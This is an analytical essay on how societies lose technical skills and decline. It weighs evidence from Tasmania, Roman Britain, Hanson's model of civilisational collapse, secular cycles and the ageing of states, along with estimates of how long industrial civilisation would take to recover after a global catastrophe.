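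Other archaeologists think Tasmanians made sensible choices. Harry Allen argued in 1979 that seals and seabirds were a better use of people's time than fish. Ron Vanderwal suggested that grease protected the skin from the weather better than clothing did. Tasmanians may never have fished at all, because the fish bones at Rocky Cape could have come from the stomachs of butchered seals. Henrich objects that people kept eating seals long after the fish bones disappear.

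He replies mainly by comparing Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America. The peoples there lived in a similar but colder climate and also hunted seals and birds. They fished with nets, lines and barbed spears, sewed capes and moccasins, and made bone-tipped arrows in a 14-step process. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had contact with larger groups to the north.

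This comparison suggests that the cold coast probably did not make all such equipment pointless. Some Tasmanian choices may still have been sensible, because the value of fishing depends on what else people could catch in the same time. Henrich is right that a separate explanation for each of a dozen missing tools would be unconvincing. But Tasmania is a weaker example of lost skill than its fame suggests, because the certain losses may amount only to bone points and perhaps fishing, and a change in how people got their food might explain those.

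### Techniques that lose their customers

People can also stop passing on a technique because it is no longer profitable. *Technological progress and regress in pre-industrial times* (Aiyar, Dalgaard and Moav, 2008) models this process. In the model, each technique has a fixed cost, such as building a kiln, so producers use it only if they have enough customers. The next generation learns only the techniques that are in use. If no one in that generation sees a kiln working, the knowledge is lost until someone rediscovers it.

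In the model, if land is unchanged, the number of techniques worth using is proportional to

L^(a/(1+a))

where L is the working population and a, which must be below 0.5, measures how strongly production responds to labour. Suppose a is 0.4 and an epidemic kills half the population. The number of techniques in use falls to 0.5^0.286, or 82 per cent of its old level. The population then begins to grow back, as it did after the Black Death, but the abandoned techniques do not return with it. If people rediscover or invent 1 per cent more techniques each generation, they need about 20 generations, or 500 years, to make up the loss. Until then production is lower, and the land supports fewer people.

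This offers a reason, missing from the simple Malthusian model of post-Roman Europe, why a temporary shock should depress population for centuries. The result depends on people forgetting techniques they don't use. If they remembered them, both population and technique would recover quickly. The authors think this assumption is reasonable for periods before printing and mass schooling, when most practical knowledge existed only in people's heads.

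Aiyar and colleagues use Roman building as their main example. Large brickworks supplied prefabricated materials, and builders finished the Baths of Caracalla in Rome, 228 metres long, in about five years. Medieval cathedrals of comparable size often took 50 to 100 years. They attribute the difference to a fall in demand that ended large-scale brickmaking and its division of labour. The fall in demand probably did end the brickworks, but the building times are poor evidence of lost technique, because an emperor could pay thousands of workers at once, while a cathedral chapter built when it had money.

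They also apply the model to Easter Island, where they argue that deforestation cut the population before Europeans arrived in 1722, and that people then forgot how to move their giant statues and build good boats. But J. Víctor Moreno-Mayar and colleagues (2024) analysed the genomes of 15 islanders from museum collections and found no sign of a population collapse in the seventeenth century. The loss of the islanders' script, rongorongo, is better documented and seems closer to what happened to the polar Inuit. In the 1860s slave raids and smallpox killed nearly everyone who could read it, and by the 1870s only about 110 people were left on the island.

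Tasmania does not fit the model easily either, because there is no clear evidence that the island's population fell before the bone tools disappeared. The model suits large economies with specialised trades, such as Roman Britain, where potters lost their customers.

In such economies the two kinds of loss can reinforce each other, because demand determines how many people learn a craft. Suppose a province of two million people supports 2,000 potters, and their technique has a difficulty of 7 in Henrich's model. The threshold for that difficulty is 616 potters, so the craft improves. If trade fails and there is work for only 200, average skill falls by 1.1β a generation, even if the province still has two million people.

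## Whether rise and fall repeats at every scale

The polar Inuit numbered about two hundred when they lost the kayak, and Song China had over a hundred million people when it lost its great clock. Setbacks in groups of such different sizes lend some support to the claim that rise and fall is fractal, meaning that it looks alike at every scale.

The claim that rise and fall repeats at every scale can mean simply that groups of every size sometimes decline, which is true but of little use for forecasting. Forecasting a large fall in world output requires the stronger claim that declines are proportionally about as large at every scale. The world would then be as likely to lose 80 per cent of its output as a town is.

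### What self-similarity means

Mathematicians call a series self-similar if its changes over long periods look, statistically, like enlarged copies of its changes over short ones. Let x(t) be the logarithm of output in year t, minus its long-run trend. The series is self-similar if, for any stretch factor c,

x(t + cs) − x(t) has the same distribution as c^H × [x(t + s) − x(t)]

where s is a number of years and H is a constant between 0 and 1. In a random walk, where each year's change is independent of the last, H is 0.5. If output typically moves 10 per cent away from its trend in 25 years, it then moves about 20 per cent in 100 years and 40 per cent in 400.

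A cycle of fixed length fails this test, so it is not strictly self-similar. If output rises and falls every 250 years, it can change a lot over 125 years, but its net change over 250 years is close to zero.

Nobody appears to have tested historical output in this way, and the data would hardly allow it. The Chinese estimates, among the longest available, cover 860 years with two long gaps, so they contain only two separate stretches of 400 years. P2P Foundation's *Fractal Evolution of the World System* describes a bolder claim by Tessaleno Devezas and George Modelski, who argued in 2003 that the world system evolves through nested, self-similar processes lasting from one generation to 250 generations. At 25 years to a generation, the longest process takes over 6,000 years, which is longer than written history, so the written record can't show whether it repeats.

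Hall and Turchin make a looser claim in *Lessons from Population Ecology for World-Systems Analyses of Long-Distance Synchrony* (2007). They observe that chiefdoms, empires and the modern system of states all go through cycles, and that every large network of societies expands and contracts. They infer that the cause cannot be specific to one way of producing goods. But similar cycles can have different causes. A chiefdom may break up because its leader dies, and an empire because it cannot pay its army.

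### Hanson's two trends

In *This Too Shall Pass*, on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson begins with two historical trends that point in opposite directions. One is that the world economy has grown roughly exponentially for 20,000 years, with jumps in the growth rate about 10,000 and 300 years ago. The largest documented fall came with the Black Death, which killed about 16 per cent of the world's people and reduced output by a smaller percentage. On this evidence, even a 16 per cent fall looks unlikely in the next few centuries.

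The other trend is the fate of regional civilisations, which Hanson defines as regions whose people share a culture and a great deal of trade, travel, conversation and government. He lists ten: Rome, the Maya, the Khmer, Han China, Byzantium, Mesopotamia, the Inca, the Aztecs, Egypt and the Indus valley. Their median decline was over 80 per cent, and the median time from peak to trough was about 2.5 centuries.

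Hanson then looks for the simplest model that produces both trends. In his model, civilisations appear at random, and each one rises and then falls, largely independently of the others. World output can still grow if new civilisations appear more often or reach greater heights. The largest civilisation's share of world output has also increased over time, so the heights must have grown faster than the world economy. If the whole world is now one civilisation, its fall will be worldwide. Hanson therefore predicts a big fall within the next few centuries. He notes that a decline of 80 per cent could leave about 1.6 billion people.

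Some readers object that no single ruler governs the world. Hanson replies that a civilisation is defined by whatever makes its parts rise and fall together, and he thinks that trade, travel and talk do this more than shared government. Others object that ten cases are too few. He answers that the fractal pattern adds more cases, because human groups have grown about ten-million-fold in size over the history of the species, and groups of all these sizes seem to rise and fall. He cites a passage on different scales in Peter Turchin's *The Great Holocene Transformation* (2025) as support.

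### Adding regions together

The two trends are compatible because an average varies less than its parts. Suppose the world has N regions of equal size. Let σ be the volatility of each region, meaning the standard deviation of its change in output over a century, and let ρ be the correlation between any two regions. World output is the average of the regions, so its variance contains N terms of σ² and N(N − 1) terms of ρσ², all divided by N²:

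world variance = σ²[1/N + (1 − 1/N)ρ]

The table uses ten regions with a volatility of 40 per cent. The last column assumes a normal distribution and no underlying growth.

| Correlation (ρ) | World volatility | Chance of a world fall of 30% or more in a century |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 21% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 16% |
| 0.8 | 36% | 20% |
| 1 | 40% | 23% |

The world varies as much as a single region only in the last row, where all the regions move together. At any lower correlation, proportional swings are smaller for the world than for a region, so the strong fractal claim fails at the largest scale. Hanson says that separate civilisations rose and fell with only weak correlation, so his forecast depends on that correlation having increased a great deal, and his ten civilisations cannot show that it has.

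The world economy is more volatile when regions produce unequal shares of its output. If one region produces half of world output and five others a tenth each, the sum of the squared shares, 0.30, replaces 1/N. World volatility is then about 22 per cent instead of 13 if the regions are uncorrelated. Hanson is right that the growing share of the largest civilisation matters, even if the others remain independent of it.

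### How the ten were chosen and what fell

Hanson does not explain how he chose his ten civilisations, but most are famous partly because they fell. Japan seems to meet his definition and has had no comparable fall. China appears only as the Han, though it later reunited and far exceeded its Han population. Leaving out such cases raises the median decline.

In *Civs Rot* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson divides the history of an impressive civilisation into four periods: poor, divided and stable; rich, united and growing; rich, united and shrinking; and poor, divided and stable again. He accepts that choosing an impressive period explains why the time before it looks worse. But he denies that this choice explains the later decline, and infers that something he calls "culture" must have decayed first.

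This inference is weak, because any peak has lower values on both sides. If someone rolls a die a thousand times and picks the ten consecutive rolls with the highest total, the next ten will almost certainly have a lower total, even though the die hasn't changed. One of Hanson's readers says that civilisations fall much faster than they rise, which would be better evidence. In many simple random processes, the fall from a peak is on average as fast as the rise to it, so a consistent difference would suggest that some real mechanism causes the falls.

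A list of completed falls also cannot show how soon the next one will come. Suppose a civilisation at its highest level so far has a 10 per cent chance in each century of beginning its final decline. Every such civilisation eventually falls, so a list of past civilisations would show a 100 per cent failure rate. But one that still exists would have only a 27 per cent chance of beginning its final decline within three centuries.

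The figure of 80 per cent is just as uncertain, because Hanson does not say what declined. For Rome, the decline could be 97 per cent in the capital's population, about two thirds in the lead found in Greenland ice, or about a sixth in Europe's population by 450. For Han China, the registered population fell from about 56 million in 157 to about 16 million in 280, but much of that was because officials had lost track of households.

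Hanson's figures suggest that the 80 per cent cannot refer to population in both cases. He says Rome and Han China fell at roughly the same time, which implies that their losses overlapped. If each had a fifth of the world's people, which is probably a cautious estimate, and lost 80 per cent of them, world population would have fallen by 32 per cent with no growth elsewhere. Hanson puts the doubling time of farming societies at about 1,000 years, so the rest of the world would have grown by 19 per cent in 250 years, reducing the overall loss to about 21 per cent. That is still more than in the Black Death, which he treats as the largest fall on record.

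Estimates of ancient world population are too rough to rule out a fall of that size, but the 80 per cent more likely measures something like territory, towns or political power for at least some of the ten. If so, Hanson has no good reason to apply it to the number of people alive today.

### Rivals and trading partners

In the comments on Overcoming Bias, one reader argues that past civilisations fell because rivals took what they had, and that a single world civilisation has no rivals. Hanson replies that many civilisations decayed from within, and that invaders usually finished off societies already weakened by other causes. Another reader doubts that all the peoples Europeans conquered overseas happened to be weak at the time, and Hanson replies that this was "a very unusual case". But that case includes the Inca and the Aztecs, two of his ten examples. Invaders from another continent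 conquered both, and the diseases they brought killed most of the population.

James Bennett's computer simulation of states in Africa, Europe and Asia gives Hanson some support. In *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* (2022), about 30 per cent of simulated states collapse from within, and growing neighbours annex the rest. Larger states are more likely to collapse from within because few rivals are strong enough to conquer them, and all the largest empires in the simulation end this way. Scheidel (2026), in *Toward a New Universal History?*, a review of Turchin's book, is impressed that such a simple model reproduces the spread of states between 1500 BC and AD 1500 quite accurately. However, Bennett's model assumes that every farming state is subject to internal collapse, so it cannot show that real empires were. If that assumption is correct, the model shows that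 removing rivals would not make a state safe.

Rivalry may also have helped societies improve. Turchin's main argument in *The Great Holocene Transformation* is that competition between societies over the past 10,000 years, especially war, drove them to become larger and to develop institutions that let more people cooperate. If he is right, a world without competing societies would have less to stop its institutions from getting worse. Hanson's explanation is similar. He suspects that wealth and size reduce the variety of local cultures and the pressure on them, so harmful habits can spread unchecked. We can't tell from either argument how quickly this decline would happen, or whether competition between today's states is enough to prevent it.

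Trade could make a worldwide collapse either more or less likely. It can spread failure, as when Roman potteries closed and left distant customers without pots, and this raises ρ in the formula. But a region that can import grain after a bad harvest has smaller swings of its own, which lowers σ. If integration raised ρ from 0 to 0.5 and cut σ from 40 to 15 per cent, world volatility would drop from 13 to 11 per cent. During the pandemic in 2020, output fell in most countries at once, yet world output fell by only about 3 per cent and recovered the following year. We can infer little from this moderate shock about a much larger one, especially since trade can speed recovery only while some trading partners are still able to help.

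Other readers reply that industrial society is too different from ancient ones for the comparison to work. One argues that people can now overcome conditions that would once have killed them because they use about a thousand times as much energy per head as people did before industry. Correcting two errors in the reader's arithmetic reduces that ratio to about 16. The reader's world total of 600 exajoules, divided among 8 billion people, is 75,000 megajoules each per year, not 750,000. The reader assumes that a pre-industrial household of six burned 5 kilograms of firewood a day, which at about 15 megajoules per kilogram is roughly 4,500 megajoules per person per year, not 730. The difference is still large, but it protects people only while they can produce and deliver the energy.

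### Secular cycles

Peter Turchin and Sergey Nefedov describe a more specific pattern in *Secular Cycles* (2009), which covers England, France, Russia and Rome. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), they argue that farming states go through cycles of about three hundred years. Population and trade grow and empires prosper in the good phase, then war and famine spread and states break down in the bad phase.

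The theory starts from Malthus, but limited land alone does not produce a cycle, because population could rise to the limit and stay there. Swings develop when the response to crowding comes late. Turchin explains this with predators and prey. Predators take time to multiply after their prey does, and time to starve after it becomes scarce.

A small calculation shows the effect of delay. Suppose the land can support 100 people, and in each generation the population changes by 0.8 times the gap between 100 and its current size. A population of 60 then grows to 92, 98 and 100. If the change depends instead on the previous generation's gap, a population that has been 60 for two generations goes to 92, 124, 130, 111 and 87. The delay makes the population overshoot the limit and then fall below it.

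In Turchin and Nefedov's theory, much of the delay in recovery comes from the upper class. According to Slate Star Codex, nobles can become too numerous because they eat better and may have more surviving children, and because commoners join their ranks in good times. Nobles also come to expect more luxury during a boom. Then famine or plague kills many peasants but few nobles, leaving about as many nobles to live off far fewer peasants. The nobles fight over what remains, which can keep a state in crisis even after land has become plentiful.

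The mechanism is plausible for farming states, but it gives little support to a fractal law. Its cycles typically last two or three centuries, whereas a strictly self-similar series has no typical cycle length. It also requires peasants, landlords and a shortage of land, so it cannot explain why a band of foragers or an industrial economy would decline. It does not fit post-Roman Europe very well either. On Frier's estimates, the western provinces took about a thousand years to regain their population, which is three to four times the length of a cycle.

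Turchin and Nefedov describe what happens within states, and *A Multilevel Spiral model* adds processes that operate between them. This is a reasonable way to study several scales together, but it implies that states and networks of states fall for partly different reasons. The claim that rise and fall is fractal would have better support if the causes were similar at every level.

Turchin's later work draws on much more data. Scheidel reports that one statistical component captures 79 per cent of the variation in complexity among 536 societies, so most of them lie near a single line from simple to complex. This makes it easier to say that a society has risen or fallen, but it does not show that falls are proportionally the same size everywhere. Historians have given the work little scrutiny. When Scheidel looked up the 20 most recent works citing *Secular Cycles*, none was conventional historical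 scholarship.

### The ageing of states

Hanson's model would be more convincing if large societies became more fragile as they aged. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The vulnerability of aging states* using survival analysis, which doctors use to study the risk of death at each age. They found that a state's risk of ending rose steeply for about its first two centuries and then levelled off. The sample was 324 premodern states, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), and Resilience reports similar results from a second database of 291. The pattern appeared in Europe, the early Americas and China, where, according to Washington State University, dynasties lasted at most about 300 years.

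One of the researchers, the archaeologist Timothy Kohler, concludes that droughts and other disasters are often only triggers, whose effect depends on what is happening inside a society. The study suggests several possible reasons why societies grow weaker, including inequality and damage to the environment, but the pattern of ages does not show which is right.

The end of a state is also a poor measure of collapse. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) describes the larger database, which now covers over 440 states. Some of its endings are full collapses, but others are coups that replaced one Chinese dynasty with another. Rome's change from republic to empire can also count as an ending, although lead production rose soon afterwards. The database excludes the Maya and the Indus valley, two of Hanson's ten, because of doubts about whether they were states or when they began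 and ended.

The database's rules for inclusion may create part of the apparent ageing. A state needed institutions that could work without relying on its ruler's charisma, so a conqueror's realm that broke up when he died might not qualify. Leaving out such short-lived states would make young states look safer than they were, and the risk would seem to rise with age.

Kemp also describes two earlier studies that reached different results. Samuel Arbesman found a constant risk among 42 ancient empires, so that an empire aged 200 was no more likely to end than one aged 20. A study of 22 Chinese dynasties found that lifespans followed a power law, in which the number of cases falls by the same factor each time the lifespan doubles. A fractal process would produce this kind of pattern. But under a power law, the risk of ending declines with age, whereas Scheffer and colleagues found that it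 rises. Twenty-two dynasties are also too few to distinguish a power law from other lopsided distributions.

### Thirty thousand years of downturns

The best evidence that decline happens in many kinds of societies comes from prehistory. In *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (2024), Riris, Silva and colleagues studied 16 regions from the Arctic to the tropics, covering 30,000 years. They used the number of radiocarbon dates from each period as a proxy for population, since more people leave more charcoal and bone. They counted a downturn whenever the number of dates fell clearly below the level expected from steady growth, and found 154. The median downturn lasted 98 years, but 29 lasted more than 500.

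Most of these falls were much smaller than Hanson's 80 per cent. Riris and colleagues scored how well a population withstood a downturn, using a formula that simplifies to (1 − d)/(1 + d), where d is the proportion lost. A fall of 80 per cent would score 0.11. When they grouped downturns by cause, the median scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.79, which correspond to falls of about 21 and 12 per cent. They describe only a third of the downturns as drops of more than half.

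Foragers and farmers on several continents all suffered declines, so the study supports the loose version of the fractal claim, but not the idea that declines of 80 per cent are normal at every scale. The comparison isn't exact, because radiocarbon dates can blur a short, sharp fall. Riris and colleagues also left out published studies that reported no downturns, so their sample cannot show how often a region escaped one.

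Their main conclusion is that populations with more frequent downturns withstood later ones better and recovered more fully. They suggest that survivors may have learned more about their land and strengthened their ties with neighbours. Farmers and herders had downturns more often than most other groups, which may have made them more resilient over time. By this reasoning, people in a world economy that has rarely suffered a large fall would have little practice in recovering from one.

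However, part of this link between frequency and resilience may come from how frequency was measured. The measure divides each downturn's place in its region's sequence by that downturn's length, so a region's fifth downturn scores 100 per thousand years if it lasted 50 years but only 10 if it lasted 500. Short downturns therefore tend to count as frequent, and they could have been milder simply because they had less time to deepen.

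### Growth modes

In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. Three modes of growth, which he called hunting, farming and industry, described the series well. Each mode multiplied output by a few hundred, or about eight doublings, and grew roughly a hundred times faster than the one before. He took this pattern as weak evidence that a new mode might begin within a century, with output doubling in days instead of years.

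One of his fits was a sum of exponentials, which in simplified form is

Y(t) = a₁2^(t/d₁) + a₂2^(t/d₂) + a₃2^(t/d₃) + …

where Y is world output, the a's are positive constants and each d is a doubling time. Every term grows, so the total can never fall. The equation therefore leaves out the possibility that *This Too Shall Pass* is about. But it was a reasonable description of a series whose largest recorded drop was under 16 per cent. The two forecasts differ mainly because the older one treats the world as a single growing economy, and the newer one treats it as the latest in a line of civilisations. One relies on three modes and the other on ten civilisations, so neither has many cases behind it.

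Hanson came closest to a fractal law in a 2017 post, *The Great Cycle Rule*, reproduced in the online collection *Our Past*. He noticed that the best-known cycle of each era lasts about a quarter to a third of that era's doubling time.

| Era | Doubling time | Best-known cycle | Cycle ÷ doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 250,000 years | Ice ages, 100,000 years | 0.40 |
| Farming | 1,000 years | Empires, 200–300 years | 0.20–0.30 |
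| Industry | 15 years | Business cycle, 5 years | 0.33 |

This is a kind of self-similarity, because the cycles look alike once time is measured in doublings. But the rule is based on only three cases, and Hanson chose the cycles because people discuss them most. Slow changes in the Earth's orbit set the timing of the ice ages, so foragers' growth rate cannot explain that timing. The rule also fits poorly with his later forecast. If each era has its own main cycle, the rise and fall of empires over two or three centuries belonged to the farming era, and the main cycle in an industrial economy should be a recession every five years or so.

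## Whether a modern collapse could be undone

After Rome fell, Western Europeans could relearn lost skills from Constantinople and Baghdad. Survivors of a worldwide collapse would have no such neighbours. They might not need outside help if progress can no longer be reversed for long, because people have copied the important knowledge so widely that it could not stay lost. But if some losses are permanent, an industrial society that fell far enough might never rebuild.

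### Why modern knowledge is hard to lose

Archimedes's *Method* nearly disappeared because so few people had copied it, and printing makes such a loss much less likely. If a catastrophe gives every copy of a book a 99 per cent chance of destruction, the chance of losing all of five copies is 0.99^5, or 95 per cent. With 1,000 copies in separate places, it is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. The second figure is too low if a single cause, such as centuries of damp and neglect, can affect every library.

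Luisa Rodriguez, who studied recovery from global catastrophes for the Forethought Foundation, counts about 2.6 million libraries in the world. About 700,000 are in countries with neither nuclear weapons nor nuclear-armed allies. About 80,000 are in countries that would probably stay out of a nuclear war and that have very dry regions, where books can last for centuries.

Useful techniques also spread because they help the people who use them. A village that boils its water and rotates its crops will lose fewer children than its neighbours, who can copy it or fall behind. Rodriguez uses a similar argument against the fear that survivors of a technological disaster would reject technology for good. Every surviving group would have to agree to give it up and keep to that decision for centuries. Enforcing a ban worldwide would take the kind of weapons and surveillance that the survivors had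 given up.

However, competition preserves a technique only while it is profitable. In fifth-century Britain, a large kiln would have given its owner no advantage over the neighbours, because it would have had no customers.

### Why it could still slip

Rodriguez says that the Romans, unlike modern people, had not mastered books. But Western builders stopped using Roman concrete despite having Vitruvius's book, and Song officials could not rebuild Su Song's clock even with his. Modern survivors would have far more copies and better scientific explanations, but a manual still leaves out much of what a skilled worker knows. Rodriguez accepts that this is true of medicine and science, and expects some skills to decline while groups are small, as in Henrich's model.

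Long supply chains are another weakness. If a product needs 50 inputs and each has a 98 per cent chance of staying available, the chance of having all 50 is 36 per cent. A mechanic in northern Europe with a perfect manual for making tyres would still need rubber from the tropics. People can often improvise, at least for a while. During the world wars, European drivers ran cars on gas made from wood, and prisoners of war built radios with razor blades and pencils. Bosnian civilians in the 1990s made floating generators out of car alternators, but the alternators, like the razor blades, had come from working factories.

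The number of survivors may matter even more. If 99 per cent of people died, about 80 million would be left. A factory that needs 100 million customers to cover its costs could not reopen, however well its engineers understood it. A smithy or a small water turbine needs far fewer customers. Knowledge therefore seems much more likely to survive than output, and survivors would probably fall back on techniques that suited a smaller population.

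### Recoveries since 1870

Modern economies have recovered from very large losses. *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870* (Barro and Ursúa, 2008) identifies 152 falls of at least 10 per cent in output per head across 36 countries. The average fall was 21 to 22 per cent and lasted about three and a half years. The Second World War brought the worst falls, of 74 per cent in Germany, 66 per cent in Greece and 50 per cent in Japan. All three countries later became far richer than they had been before the war.

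Recovery was often incomplete in another sense, because consumer spending stayed below the path it would otherwise have followed. In *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters* (2010), Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues estimated that spending fell by about 30 per cent over six years in a typical disaster, and that people later regained only about half of the loss. The remaining gap of 15 per cent below that path equals about eight years' growth at 2 per cent a year, the average in these countries. Economists call such a loss permanent even though spending soon passes its old peak.

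These samples may also leave out some of the worst cases, because governments in severe trouble stop collecting statistics. Barro and Ursúa excluded Malaysia and Singapore from their main analysis because they lacked wartime figures, and had not yet assembled usable data for Russia.

The bombing of Japan is the best-studied example of physical destruction. American bombers destroyed almost half the buildings in 66 cities and killed about 300,000 people. The economists Davis and Weinstein (2002) followed 303 cities, bombed and unbombed, and asked how much of each city's wartime loss of population lasted. In simplified form, they estimated

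growth in 1947–60 = (ρ − 1) × growth in 1940–47 + other factors

where growth refers to a city's population and ρ is the share of a shock that persists. If ρ is 1, the damage is permanent. If ρ is 0, it disappears, because a city that lost 20 per cent in the war grows by about 20 per cent more than otherwise afterwards. The estimate of ρ − 1 was −1.05, so the typical city had regained its relative size by 1960. After adjusting for growth before the war, Davis and Weinstein found about three quarters of the recovery by 1960 and all of it by 1965. Even Hiroshima, where the atomic bomb killed over a fifth of the residents, returned to its pre-war growth trend.

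Industry recovered as well as population. In a later study of 114 cities, Davis and Weinstein found that a typical city regained its share of manufacturing and even the particular industries it had lost. In Hiroshima, people and jobs had returned to their old pattern across the city within five years, according to *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure* (2024). Results from elsewhere vary more, and *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* describes the research on bombing as mixed.

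Population shares cannot show whether Japan as a whole recovered. If bombing had halved the population of every city, each city's share would have stayed the same. About 80 per cent of the cities were almost undamaged and could supply people and materials to the rest. Davis and Weinstein found that reconstruction money aimed at particular places had little effect, but they did not count national programmes such as food aid.

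The slump after communism lasted longer than most wartime ones. Official output fell by 13 per cent in the Czech Republic and 77 per cent in Georgia, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Myth of Output Collapse after Communism* (2000). Growth returned after two years in Poland and eight in Ukraine. Inter Press Service puts Russia's fall at 45 per cent between 1989 and 1998. Russia regained its 1990 output in about 2007, but Ukraine still had not by 2021.

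Aslund (2001) argues that output fell much less than the statistics suggest, because those from both before and after the change were badly flawed. He may well be right about output, but the hardship was real: Russia's death rate rose from 1 per cent a year in the 1980s to over 1.5 per cent in 1994. The depth of a country's fall was a poor guide to its later growth. In a comparison by the think tank Bruegel (2023), Georgia had much better long-term growth than Russia or Ukraine.

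All these countries recovered within a working world economy. Japan received American aid, and Russia could sell oil and buy foreign machinery. Their people also kept most of their knowledge. In the Japanese cities that suffered casualties, the average death toll was about 1 per cent of residents, so most of those who had fled could return to their old trades. These cases are good evidence that people can replace buildings and machines quickly, but weak evidence about recovery from a collapse that leaves no outside suppliers and kills most of the people who know how to rebuild.

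### Estimates of rebuilding time

Rodriguez tried to estimate how long recovery would take if survivors lost both industry and farming. She wrote the study in 2019–20 and later published it with a warning that parts were probably wrong. Farming arose independently in several regions within about 5,000 years, once the climate stabilised after the last ice age. She therefore expects survivors with a suitable climate to start farming again within years. Industrialisation happened only once, so she had to guess how long it normally takes.

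She assumed that a farming society has the same small chance of industrialising in every year. The chance that it has done so by year *t* is then

P(t) = 1 − exp(−t/μ)

where μ is the average wait. Her central guess for μ is 10,000 years, which gives a 90 per cent range of about 500 to 30,000. In her pessimistic version, a society has only a 10 per cent chance of industrialising as early as ours did, and the average wait is about 90,000 years.

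She then estimated how much faster the second attempt would go.

| Influence | Speed compared with the first time |
|---|---|
| Leftover goods, less the resources already used up | 0.5–1.5 |
| Knowledge from books and objects | 1.1–2 |
| Faster population growth | 1.1–3 |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5–10 |
| Distrust of technology | 0.9–1 |
| All five multiplied together | 2.7–90 |

Dividing the waits by these speeds gives her final ranges of 100 to 3,700 years for the central case and 1,000 to 33,000 for the pessimistic one. Most of the speed-up comes from her estimate for institutions and values, which she calls "very speculative". Without it, the central range becomes roughly 1,100 to 18,000 years. The final ranges are for the average wait, and bad luck could make the actual wait longer. If the average is 3,700 years, there is a 5 per cent chance of waiting more than 11,000.

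Rodriguez put the chance of eventual recovery at 97 to 99.99 per cent. That is roughly the chance that no natural disaster kills everyone before then, so she was assuming that people who survive long enough will industrialise. She has since become more pessimistic, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming difficult for a very long time.

Florian Jehn, who reviews research on societal collapse, instead adds up the usual length of three stages.

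| Stage | Usual length | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging to established farming | About 2,000 years | The first farming in the Near East, and the longest prehistoric downturns |
| Early farming to a complex pre-industrial society | About 2,500 years | The growth of complexity in 23 regional histories |
| Pre-industrial to industrial society | About 500 years | The falling share of workers in farming since about 1500 |

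Jehn's total is about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. He assumes a good climate and counts only how long each change took once it was under way. He leaves out the wait before it began, which for farming was most of the 200,000 years or more that modern humans have existed. His total is above Rodriguez's central range of 100 to 3,700 years but within her pessimistic one. Even this partial agreement means little, because the two differ widely on how long the individual stages would take. Jehn allows about 2,000 years for a return to farming, which Rodriguez expects within years, and 500 for an industrial revolution, which she thinks might take thousands.

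### Spent fuels and ores

Lewis Dartnell, whose book *The Knowledge* (2014) explains how survivors might rebuild basic technology, points out that industrial societies have already used up the most accessible fossil fuels. The same is true of some minerals. For example, most of the easily reached volcanic sulphur is gone, and sulphur is needed to make sulphuric acid, which is essential to making many other chemicals. Survivors could get sulphur from pyrite, a common mineral, but that would take more chemistry.

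Metals are the least worrying shortage. If 99 per cent of people died, there would be a hundred times as much scrap metal per person, and melting scrap is much easier than smelting ore. This advantage would shrink as iron rusted, so it would help more in a recovery that took centuries than in one that took tens of thousands of years.

Energy is harder to replace. An average American's way of life uses about 90,000 kilowatt-hours a year, as much as 14 horses could supply by working day and night. A traditional windmill that researchers fitted with a generator produced a little over 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year. Windmills could light homes and run workshops long before they could support modern consumption.

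Rodriguez replies that plenty of surface coal remains. In 2018 a single open mine in Wyoming produced about 100 million tons, twice Britain's output in 1850. This shows that accessible coal still exists, but the mine used enormous machines and railways, which survivors would not have at first. With only picks and carts, they might not be able to get enough coal to where they needed it.

Her other substitute is charcoal, which burns hot enough for ironmaking but needs a great deal of land. Two tonnes of firewood give about as much heat as one of coal, and a hectare of managed woodland might grow five tonnes a year. Replacing Britain's 50 million tonnes of coal in 1850 would have taken about 20 million hectares of woodland, nearly the whole of Great Britain, without counting the heavy losses in turning wood into charcoal. A thinly populated world would have much more forest per person, so a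 shortage of coal looks more likely to slow and limit a second industrialisation than to prevent it. Rodriguez thinks there are enough resources for one recovery or perhaps a few, but is much less sure about many.

### Nothing simpler to fall back on

In an essay for Aeon, Luke Kemp argues that modern people would suffer more from a collapse than many ancient peasants did, because they depend on systems they cannot replace. When New York lost power in July 1977, arson and looting spread, and police arrested 4,500 people. A century earlier, most residents would not have noticed a loss of electricity. Few people today could live off the land or even explain how a zip works, and organisations, not individuals, hold much technical knowledge. Kemp adds that a collapsing state may now lose control of nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had 39,000 of them when it broke up.

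This extends Ward-Perkins's argument about Roman pottery to a whole way of life, and it is convincing as a warning about the death toll. Roughly half the world's people depend on crops grown with synthetic nitrogen fertiliser, and older farming methods could not feed them all. The blackout is weaker evidence because it came during an economic slump, as Kemp says, and the same city had far less looting during a longer blackout in 2003.

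His doubts about recovery apply most strongly to rich cities. About a quarter of the world's workers still farm, many of them on small plots with few machines. They could teach their skills if they survived and strangers did not overrun them. Southern Britain took about three centuries to regain its Iron Age level of exchange after specialisation failed. A modern collapse could be deeper and last longer, but the British case does not suggest it would be permanent.

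### Whether industrialisation was a fluke

Rebuilding a farming society might not be enough if the first industrial revolution was very unlikely. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, argues that it was, because it came about 300,000 years into human history, happened only once and needed at least six "hard steps". The astrophysicist Brandon Carter devised this model to explain why intelligent life appeared so late on Earth. If each of *k* steps is unlikely in the time available, the chance of completing all of them by time *t* is roughly proportional to

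t^k

With six steps, halving the available time cuts the chance of success to 1/64 of what it was. Half of the worlds that succeed do so in the last 11 per cent of the available time.

The model fits a planet better than an economy. The Earth will eventually become too hot for life, so "late" has a clear meaning, but nobody knows when the time for an industrial revolution would have run out. Naudé's first steps are a large population, better knowledge and a shift towards smaller, better-educated families, all taken from the economist Oded Galor's theory of growth, in which each helps bring about the next. On that theory, industrialisation looks more like the eventual result of a slow build-up than a series of lucky breaks. Survivors would also not have to repeat every step, since some of the necessary knowledge would still be in books.

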